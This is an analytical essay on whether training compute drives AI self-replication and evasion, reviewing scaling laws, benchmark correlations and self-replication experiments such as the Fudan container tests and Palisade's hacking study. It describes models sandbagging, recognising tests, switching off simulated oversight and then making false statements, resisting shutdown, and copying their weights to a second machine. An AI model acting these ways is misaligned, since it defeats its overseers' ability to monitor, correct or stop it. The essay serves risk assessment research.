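# Does training compute drive AI self-replication and evasion skills?

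## What the claim says and what it leaves out

An AI model self-replicates when it sets up a separate, running copy of itself on another machine without human help. It evades when it avoids detection, accurate evaluation, containment or shutdown. Safety researchers test for both because a model that could do them reliably would be hard to contain once something went wrong. One explanation for these skills is that they improve as a by-product when developers use more computing power to train better programmers or planners, even if nobody aims for them.

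The claim that more training compute makes AI models better at self-replication and evasion matters in practice because compute is easier to measure than dangerous skills, and some laws already single out models by how much compute was used to train them. But it combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

### Four claims in a row

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

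1. More training compute gives a model more general capability.
2. General capability includes the component skills of replication and evasion, such as writing code, administering a server or noticing that a task looks like a test.
3. Enough component skill adds up to success at the whole sequence.
4. Success becomes harm only if a model or a person uses it.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, trace a similar path from compute to loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts its data), from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because each step is an imperfect correlation. A chain of imperfect correlations does not guarantee that the first and last items are correlated. If compute correlates at 0.7 with general capability, and general capability correlates at 0.7 with skill at replication, the correlation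 between compute and replication skill could still be zero.

The best evidence for a link between training compute and general capability would be a family of models that differ only in training compute and are tested on the same tasks. Scaling laws, which relate compute to loss, give general support for the link but do not establish it for every skill. Heim and Koessler point to tasks on which larger models did worse, and to others on which scores seem to jump.

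Researchers connect general capability to replication and evasion skills through component tests, each covering one thing that replication requires. For the claim to hold, scores on these tests have to rise too, not only scores in mathematics or coding.

An end-to-end test asks for the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the security lab Palisade Research, gives an example: an agent had to break into a target server and install a full copy of the model and its software there, and the last milestone was a replica that answered requests. Component results cannot stand in for a test like this. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which models of 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps and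 then made mistakes when they had to put the steps together. GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed the full sequence, in a simplified setting. That qualification matters too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats findings on replication and shutdown resistance as early evidence about components, obtained with a particular model, scaffold, environment, task and budget. (A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions.)

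Whether success leads to harm depends on other factors too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Propensity is how likely a model is to use an ability without being told to. The Palisade agents had a prompt instructing them to replicate, so their results are evidence about ability but not propensity, which has to be tested in models without such instructions. A person with bad intentions could also write such a prompt, so harm does not require a model to act uninstructed.

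Even when a model uses its replication skills, its copies may not last. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), replication lasts only if copies appear faster than defenders remove them. If each copy produces another every four days on average, but defenders remove each copy after an average of two, the population halves about every three days, however capable the model is. Training compute may affect how fast copies appear, but the speed of removal depends largely on the defenders.

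### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

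For language models a short formula gives a serviceable estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the numerical values the model uses for each token) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

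Take a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

About 33,000 A100s running at their rated speed would take a week to do that much computation. A real training run needs more chips or more time, since chips do not sustain their rated speed.

The formula omits data quality and algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Two models with the same C can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do. People also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the long initial run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in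 training compute would. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues observed that gains increasingly come from this later stage, so a count that stops at pre-training now misses more of what determines a model's capability.

### What a running copy needs

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that operators can run more instances of a trained model without repeating the training, although each instance still requires computation, memory and energy. The computation a trained model uses while it works on a task is its inference compute. The 70-billion-parameter model above needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A long task of a million tokens therefore takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one forty-five-millionth of the training compute. A copy has the benefit of the whole training run, but making and running it requires only moving a file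 and finding somewhere to run it.

Finding somewhere to run the model is still a constraint. Its weights alone take up 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Compressing them to half a byte per parameter reduces that to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, a news report on the Palisade study, notes that a rogue agent outside the laboratory would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough graphics processors on its own.

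A model can also need a lot of memory but relatively little compute per token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models in the Palisade tests, has 122 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them for each token. It needs a seventh as much computation per token as the 70-billion model, but its parameters take up 244 gigabytes at two bytes each.

More training compute can therefore make a model harder to copy, which complicates the simple version of the claim. This happens when a developer makes the model bigger, because the files grow and fewer machines can hold them, but not when a developer trains a small model on more data. The same 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would train a 9-billion-parameter model on about 117 trillion tokens, if that much useful text could be found, and the files would be about an eighth of the size. In tests by Zhou and Freeman, a 9-billion-parameter model did the setup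 itself and got inference (the running of a trained model) working on eight of the nine types of hardware. Knowing how much training compute a developer used is not enough to tell which kind of model they built.

Inference compute also affects skill directly. Bengio and colleagues describe reasoning systems that solve harder problems by working through intermediate steps before answering, which takes more compute per answer. A test score therefore reflects the compute used during the test as well as the model's training.

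### Self-replication, and the wider idea of ARA

Researchers define self-replication slightly differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete, working copy of the model's weights (its parameters), application code and runtime environment, deployed on other machines without human supervision. Copying only the weights file does not meet this definition, and neither does starting a program that never answers a request.

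Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is a broader notion that came from the evaluations team (now METR) at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) used the term for the ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to novel challenges in the wild. Under the full definition, a system must be able, on its own, to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy has failed and adopt another. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out escape from a developer's servers, so that the threshold would still be useful if the weights were stolen or leaked. Open-weight models do not need to be stolen, because anyone can download their parameters.

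The team's 2023 experiments set the pattern for much that followed. The team built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each twelve tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. The hardest included phishing a consenting student and retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) identifies three of the twelve as related to self-replication: setting up an open-source model on a rented server, writing a language-model agent, and making an agent restart automatically when its machine does.

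The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but then failed to overcome difficulties along the way. On the restart task, the Claude agent guessed wrongly where its own scaffold was stored. It then issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real scaffold had been running on that machine.

Kinniment and colleagues chose twelve tasks they thought were easier than ARA itself, so they concluded from the agents' failures that the agents were far from capable of ARA. Success on all twelve would have been much weaker evidence that the agents were capable of it. The researchers also stated explicitly that they were testing ability, not inclination. When a model refused a task, a human overseer edited out the refusal, which happened ten times in the phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

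The researchers wrote that their tests gave no good assurance that a next generation of models, built with, say, 100 times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), would fall short of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They also knew of no evidence that results on this kind of test improve continuously with scale. The one comparison they could make suggested a cause other than training compute. The release version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further to be helpful and harmless, completed three more tasks than a pre-release version. The extra fine-tuning had nothing to do with replication, though the comparison covers only one pair of models and a short list of tasks.

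### Four kinds of evasion

Evasion is a less unified skill than replication. It covers recognising tests, sandbagging, avoiding monitoring and resisting shutdown, and there is no reason to assume that training compute affects all four equally.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reproduce passages from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 during safety tests that mention the possibility that the prompt is a test. Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Avoiding monitoring means disabling or getting around the systems used to watch a model's behaviour. When given a goal to pursue "at all costs", models have switched off simulated oversight and then made false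 statements about what they had done.

A model resists shutdown when it keeps operating despite an attempt to stop it. This overlaps with replication, because a copy elsewhere survives the loss of the original. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* combines the two in one experiment, in which an automated process periodically scales down the services that agents have deployed.

Most of these behaviours depend on both skill and propensity. A model that never sandbags may be unable to or may have no tendency to, and its score would be the same either way. If larger training runs produced models that were better at sandbagging, and those models sandbagged on replication tests, the measured link between compute and replication skill would be weaker than the real one.

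### Three readings of "driver"

The claim that training compute drives these skills could mean that compute is necessary for them, sufficient for them, or one of several causes. These readings lead to different predictions.

If compute is necessary, no model trained with less than some stated amount can replicate or evade. Without a stated amount, the claim is trivial, because every model needs some compute. A single model that could do either after training with less than that amount would refute the claim. Distillation, which Bengio and colleagues describe as training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", complicates this test. A student that could replicate after training with little compute would show that its own training run did not have to be large, but it would leave open whether someone first had to do a large one.

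If compute is sufficient for a skill, a large enough training run will produce it regardless of the data, fine-tuning or scaffold. A heavily trained model that fails is evidence against this reading, provided that the testers gave it decent tools and it was not sandbagging. The two versions of GPT-4 are already evidence against it, since the difference between them came from work done after pre-training.

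The weakest and most believable reading is that more training compute raises the chance of success when everything else is held fixed. This is consistent with Kinniment and colleagues, who list better scaffolds, fine-tuning and larger models as separate ways in which agents could become more capable. But almost any upward trend seems to confirm this reading, so it is not very useful without a number, such as how far success rates rise for each tenfold increase in compute, and how that compares with spending the same money on fine-tuning, tools or longer reasoning. Rising scores across new releases do not provide that number, because developers change the data, the fine-tuning and the scaffold along with the compute.

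## Theory: why more training compute should raise replication skill

More training compute lowers a model's prediction error at a roughly known rate. This is the best-supported step in the argument that more compute should raise replication skill. The weakest step is the assumption that replication requires the same abilities that ordinary capability tests measure.

### From compute to prediction error

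A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. For each token, developers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these numbers is the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

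L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks with more tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

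For the model in the previous section, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.084, or about 1.86. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a bigger model and more text, the loss falls to about 1.81. That removes about 30% of the avoidable error, but the geometric average probability the model gives the correct next token rises only from 15.6% to 16.4%.

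The formula also quantifies the trade-off between small models, which are easy to copy, and large ones. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as the 70-billion-parameter one should end with a loss of about 1.90. The larger model would reach that loss after roughly 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of its training, so choosing the small model raises prediction error as much as cutting the large model's training compute by about four-fifths.

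These figures extrapolate well beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and the constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published values fit it poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts larger runs from smaller ones less accurately as the compute gap widens. The conclusion that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget has held up better, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that a and b are about equal.

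That ratio matters a good deal. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla had a lower loss and did better on a wide range of tasks, so models trained with equal compute can differ in skill.

The formula predicts the average loss over all the training text, not success on any particular task. Code from GitHub made up only 4% of the text in these experiments. If a model's loss on code fell by 0.1 and nothing else changed, its average loss would fall by 0.004, which is easy to miss even if the model had become much better at programming.

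### From prediction error to test scores

Lower loss usually brings better test scores, but the trend often can't be extrapolated. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of training experiments and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Results also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on one test of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. These findings do not show that scale fails to help on the other 61% of tasks, since a noisy or late improvement also counts as irregular.

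*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss have about the same capability, even if they differ in size and architecture, as long as they were pre-trained on the same data. Unfortunately, competing developers train on different data.

Combining many tests gives a clearer picture than looking at each one separately. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 base models (models without later fine-tuning to follow instructions) on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The models came from 21 families, each a series of models of different sizes. The paper then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much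 of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

A single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three for about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the tests, so Ruan and colleagues read it as general capability. Within a family, it rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

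S = θ log C + ν

S is the capability score, C is training compute, and θ and ν are constants for the family. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same amount to S. Compute explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. This is good evidence for the weakest reading of "driver", that more compute helps when everything else stays the same. The constants differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Across families, raw compute was a much worse predictor than the capability score.

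Later studies mostly agree that a few factors account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the analysis with 32 benchmarks and found that five components covered about 97% of the variation, although most of them no longer matched a clear topic such as reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and benchmarks on a single scale without assuming any relation to compute.

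Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two come from different categories. But it warns that models released years apart differ on almost any test, so data spanning several years will show high correlations even between tests on which current models diverge. Two tests can also be nearly uncorrelated despite a strong common factor across tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds such a factor in a small sample of models, but a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge.

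### Which safety tests follow compute

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took the same approach to safety tests in *Safetywashing*. They worried that developers could pass off a more capable model as a safer one if the tests mostly measured capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve standard tests, then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking matched the capability ranking. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it. About half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. In the selection below, a higher score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

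| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacks hazardous security knowledge | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
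| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |

The cybersecurity result is the most closely related to replication. Models trained with more compute tended to have more security knowledge that could be misused, and Ren and colleagues measured this correlation directly instead of inferring it from two others. But the correlation is only with knowledge, and a model can answer questions about servers without being able to run one.

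Ren and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.965 between compute and general capability among base models. This partly answers the objection that compute and replication skill could each correlate with general capability without correlating with each other. With the first correlation that high, replication skill would need a correlation of only about 0.27 with general capability, in the same set of models, to guarantee a positive correlation with compute.

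How models tend to behave is harder to predict than what they know. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure in its original 21 models, but +0.07 in 19 models added later. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of eight models operating phones, general performance correlated at 0.91 with producing a relevant action at all, but only 0.24 with choosing a safe one. General capability seems to predict fairly well whether a model can act, but it poorly predicts what the model will choose to do.

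### Why replication should share the common factor

None of the tests above requires a model to copy itself, so the argument must rest on what copying involves. Once a model has access to a second machine, it must check that the machine has enough memory, transfer very large files, install the software that runs the model, start a service and confirm that it responds. A system administrator does the same things when deploying an open-weight model. The model also needs security skills if it has no permission to use the machine. Every step can require recovering from errors, which was the main skill that Kinniment and colleagues' agents lacked in 2023.

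Developers train models on work such as deploying software because customers pay for it. A model that is good at deploying software for a customer would probably also be good at deploying a copy of itself, since the commands are largely the same.

There is also some evidence that general test scores predict performance on agent tasks, which require acting over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to fit a relation between standard test scores and performance on two collections of agent tasks, and it accurately predicted the performance of GPT-4, which they had left out of the fit. Programming scores contributed heavily to the predictions for both collections, as one would expect if agents work mostly by writing and running code. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested similar methods on the scores of 38 models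 and then forecast results in software development, cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering, all of which overlap with replication.

Ruan and colleagues had no compute figures for proprietary models such as GPT-4, and Pimpale and colleagues forecast from release dates rather than compute. Both studies support the claim that generally capable models make better agents, but the evidence linking general capability to compute has to come from the families of base models.

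### The arithmetic of a sequence

If a task has n independent steps, each with probability p of success, the chance of completing all of them is pⁿ. With four steps, a success rate of 50% per step gives about 6% overall, and 95% gives about 81%.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute triples a model's odds of completing a step. The factor of three is invented, but the pattern is the one that Ruan and colleagues assume, in which the log-odds of success rise steadily with log compute. The results would be:

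| Training compute, relative to the first model | One step | Four steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 66% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 86% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 78% |

The models in this example improve gradually, but someone who tested only the twenty-step task would see almost no successes from the first two, a few from the third, and success about half the time from the next. Small samples make the jump look sharper. If a model's true success rate is 6%, there is about a 50% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and a tester might well report that the model cannot do the task.

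By the same arithmetic, when a model's accuracy per step is already high, a small improvement lets it complete much longer tasks. Under these assumptions, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a 693-step task.

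Real steps are not independent, partly because some machines are easier than others. If a model completes 90% of steps on half the machines and 10% on the other half, its average is 50% per step, but it completes the four-step sequence 33% of the time. Multiplying the averages would give 6%. Recovering from errors also raises the success rate. A model that fails half its steps but repairs half of those failures has an effective rate of 75% per step, or 32% over four steps. However, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that step accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks. If it drops as errors pile up, multiplying a fixed per-step rate will overestimate success.

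In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute a human would need for the task. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would then complete four-hour tasks about 6% of the time, because it would have to get through four one-hour stretches, each with a 50% chance of success.

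Ord later changed his mind and concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this conclusion and cites fitted curves for leading models that imply a success rate of roughly 9% to 20% on the four-hour task. The paper also notes that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curves even if the risk within each task were constant. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between these explanations. For replication, that would mean making many attempts on the same machine, not only single attempts on many machines.

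### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have studied whether sudden jumps in ability are real. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example of an emergent ability. That would be worrying because replication requires multi-step reasoning.

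Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the underlying probability of a correct answer rises smoothly, as in the table above. Most of the jumps disappeared when the three researchers switched to continuous measures, though they accepted that some might be genuine.

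Ruan and colleagues add that earlier studies had too few models. Five models spread over several orders of magnitude can make a steep but smooth curve look like a step. When they used dozens of models, performance followed smooth S-shaped curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. They could often predict the steep part of the curve from models that scored barely better than chance.

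But continuous measures don't remove every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once pre-training loss falls below a certain level, even on continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once in small models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some discontinuities and leave others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly holds that a well-chosen measure reduces the irregularity without eliminating it.

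An all-or-nothing score is right for replication because a half-installed copy does not run. So even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that most jumps come from the choice of metric, the jump in successful copies would be real. Their argument does affect how much warning people get. If the success rates of individual steps rise smoothly, testers who record those rates can anticipate the jump. But if a necessary skill appears only once loss falls below some level, scores on the test for that skill may stay flat until shortly before the whole sequence works.

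### What a general factor cannot predict

A common factor predicts a model's average score much better than its score on any one test. If the factor explains 75% of the variance in a test's scores, models with the same general capability will still show half the original standard deviation. If it explains 50%, they will show about 70%. A developer could therefore train two models with the same general capability but very different replication skill.

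Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests what the remaining variation contains. The first component accounted for about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, had Anthropic's Claude models at one end and several OpenAI models at the other. Claude models did relatively well on tests of computer use and simulated office work, and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The author attributes this to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

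The author describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The benchmark data would look nearly the same in both worlds, and the author treats the Claude pattern as only slight evidence for the contingent one.

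In the deep world, a developer who spends more compute on making a model better at mathematics also makes it better at copying itself. In the contingent world, that happens only if some of the training covers servers, code and recovery from errors. A developer could then raise replication skill without a larger training run, by fine-tuning on that kind of work. A developer could also lower it by removing the relevant knowledge from the model. Researchers already use the WMDP questions in the table above to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge.

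## Comparisons of open-weight models of different sizes

Benchmark correlations suggest that bigger training runs improve replication skill, but a more direct test is to give models of different sizes the same replication task. This test requires open-weight models. An agent built on GPT-4 or Gemini has no access to its own weights, so any copy it made would still send requests to the developer's servers and stop working once the developer blocked it.

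### Thirty-two models and one task

For its March 2025 paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a group at Fudan University tested 32 open-weight models from nine families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters. Each model got ten trials in the same scaffold, which let it run Linux commands, read messages from background programs and declare the task finished. Before every action, the model had to describe the current state, name what was missing, note what it had learned and plan three steps ahead. The scaffold included no instructions on how to replicate.

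The agent started in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Its prompt told it to replicate itself in a second container and supplied the login details. The researchers broke the task into four milestones:

1. Log in and gain access to the second container.
2. Transfer the model's weights and the agent's code.
3. Install the missing software and start the model.
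4. Start the agent program so that it can accept tasks.

A trial succeeded only if the model and the agent program were both running in the second container and responding to requests. The researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of software to install, so an agent that only followed the list would fail.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Mistral-Large-2411, which has 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a decent personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Success rates correlated at 0.694 with scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark that covers coding, mathematics, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. No model with an average score below 39 succeeded.

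With 32 models, a correlation of 0.694 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.84. The uncertainty is larger than this because models from the same family are not independent observations. But even the low end of this interval is clearly positive, so the study supports a link between general capability and replication skill.

The threshold of 39 is less certain. A system with a low success rate can easily fail all ten trials, so some of the 21 systems with no successes may have had the ability. The threshold may just be the score at which successes become common enough to appear in ten trials.

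The paper also contains some inconsistencies. Its introduction lists reasoning, language and instruction-following as the abilities most closely related to success, while its results section lists language (0.709) and coding (0.695). The results section also refers to "nine" successful systems shortly after reporting eleven, and elsewhere the paper mentions thirty models from eight families instead of 32 from nine. The lower counts may be left over from a draft written before the researchers added the two DeepSeek models, which were released in January 2025. Without those models, there would be exactly thirty models from eight families, and if both succeeded, the earlier number of successes would have been nine.

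### The rise from 10% to 70%

To illustrate the effect of scale, the researchers say that success rises from 10% to 70% as the parameter count rises from 14 billion to 123 billion. This compares models from different families. The only 123-billion-parameter models in the study come from Mistral AI, which had no 14-billion model in the sample. The two models of about that size were Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 30% of the time, so the 10% figure is presumably for Phi-4. Microsoft and Mistral AI use different training data and fine-tuning, and either difference could account for part of the gap.

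Test conditions also varied with model size. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours per trial, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. The researchers set these limits mainly according to how long the files took to transfer, so the larger models did not necessarily have more time for the rest of the task. The larger models also probably ran in compressed form, which could have put them at a disadvantage. A 123-billion-parameter model takes up 246 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the second container had one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

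The small number of trials also makes the success rates uncertain. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 0 to 45% (the 95% interval), and seven in ten with a rate from about 35% to 93%. These intervals overlap, but the difference is still statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

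That p-value is valid only if the researchers chose the pair before seeing the results. Thirty-two systems make 496 possible pairs, and if every system had a true success rate of 40%, about five of those pairs would still differ by six or more successes. The result also depends on which 14-billion-parameter model is used. With Qwen2.5-14B in place of Phi-4, the comparison is three successes against seven, and p rises to 0.18.

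Comparisons within a model family are better evidence for an effect of scale than the comparison the researchers highlighted. Mistral-Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, failed all ten trials, while Mistral-Large-2411 succeeded in seven. The p-value for this difference is about 0.003, or about 0.02 after correcting for the six possible pairs among the four Mistral models. The larger model also overcame obstacles, such as a command that did not work, about twice as often. Mistral AI released the two models four months apart, so size may not be the only difference between them.

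The Llama models show the same pattern. Llama-3.3-70B reached 32% more milestones than Llama-3.1-70B and 371% more than Llama-3.1-8B, which implies that Llama-3.1-70B reached about 3.6 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. But the 32% improvement from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B came with no change in parameter count.

### Training compute and success rates

Estimating training compute from these sizes also requires token counts, which developers publish for only some models. The Fudan group's earlier paper gives 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-72B and more than 15 trillion for Llama-3.1-70B. By the formula C = 6ND, training took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Qwen model and at least 6.4 × 10²⁴ for the Llama model. If Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen2.5 models on the same 18 trillion tokens, the 14-billion-parameter version took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the 32-billion-parameter version about 3.5 × 10²⁴.

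In that earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested only the two large models. They told each agent to replicate itself on the machine it was already using, so it did not have to log in anywhere or reach a second container. The table combines the two experiments.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Successes in ten trials | Task |
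|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3 | Second container |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 | Second container |
| Llama-3.1-70B | at least 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 5 | Same machine |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 | Same machine |

Within each experiment, the model with more training compute did better. Across experiments, Qwen2.5-32B did better than Llama-3.1-70B, even though it had little more than half the training compute and its task was probably harder. None of these three gaps is statistically significant. The only significant gap (p ≈ 0.02) is between the first and last rows, which compare the smallest model on the harder task with the largest model on the easier one.

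Training compute orders these models fairly well, but four models with ten trials each can show little more than that, and their compute varies only fivefold. A good test would include models whose compute differs by a factor of a hundred, and enough trials to distinguish models with similar compute.

Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in nine, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). If the true rates were 50% and 90%, the researchers would have needed roughly 25 trials per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even if the difference is real, training compute is unlikely to explain it, because Qwen2.5-72B had at most 24% more. In the invented example from the previous section, where ten times the compute triples the odds of success on one step, 24% more compute would raise a 50% success rate only to 52 or 53%.

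According to the logs, the Llama agent never worked out how to replicate in three of its ten trials. In some of the failures, it did not realise that the copy needed its own running model, or it started a dummy server instead of the model. These failures could instead reflect how the two developers trained their models to use a command line, or just bad luck in a few trials.

In a similarly puzzling result from the March 2025 experiment, Qwen2.5-32B completed the task in 5.5 fewer thinking steps on average than Qwen2.5-72B, which has more than twice as many parameters. The researchers suggest that the two models have similar capability. If so, more than doubling the training compute made little difference here.

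### Was the task too easy?

The "red line" in the December paper's title suggests something more dangerous than what the agents did. In the later, harder version of the task, the prompt still contained the login details, nobody defended the second container, and the agent's folder included a script for starting the model. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves between machines for decades with far less software. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* similarly points out that the agent in the Fudan work already had access to its target.

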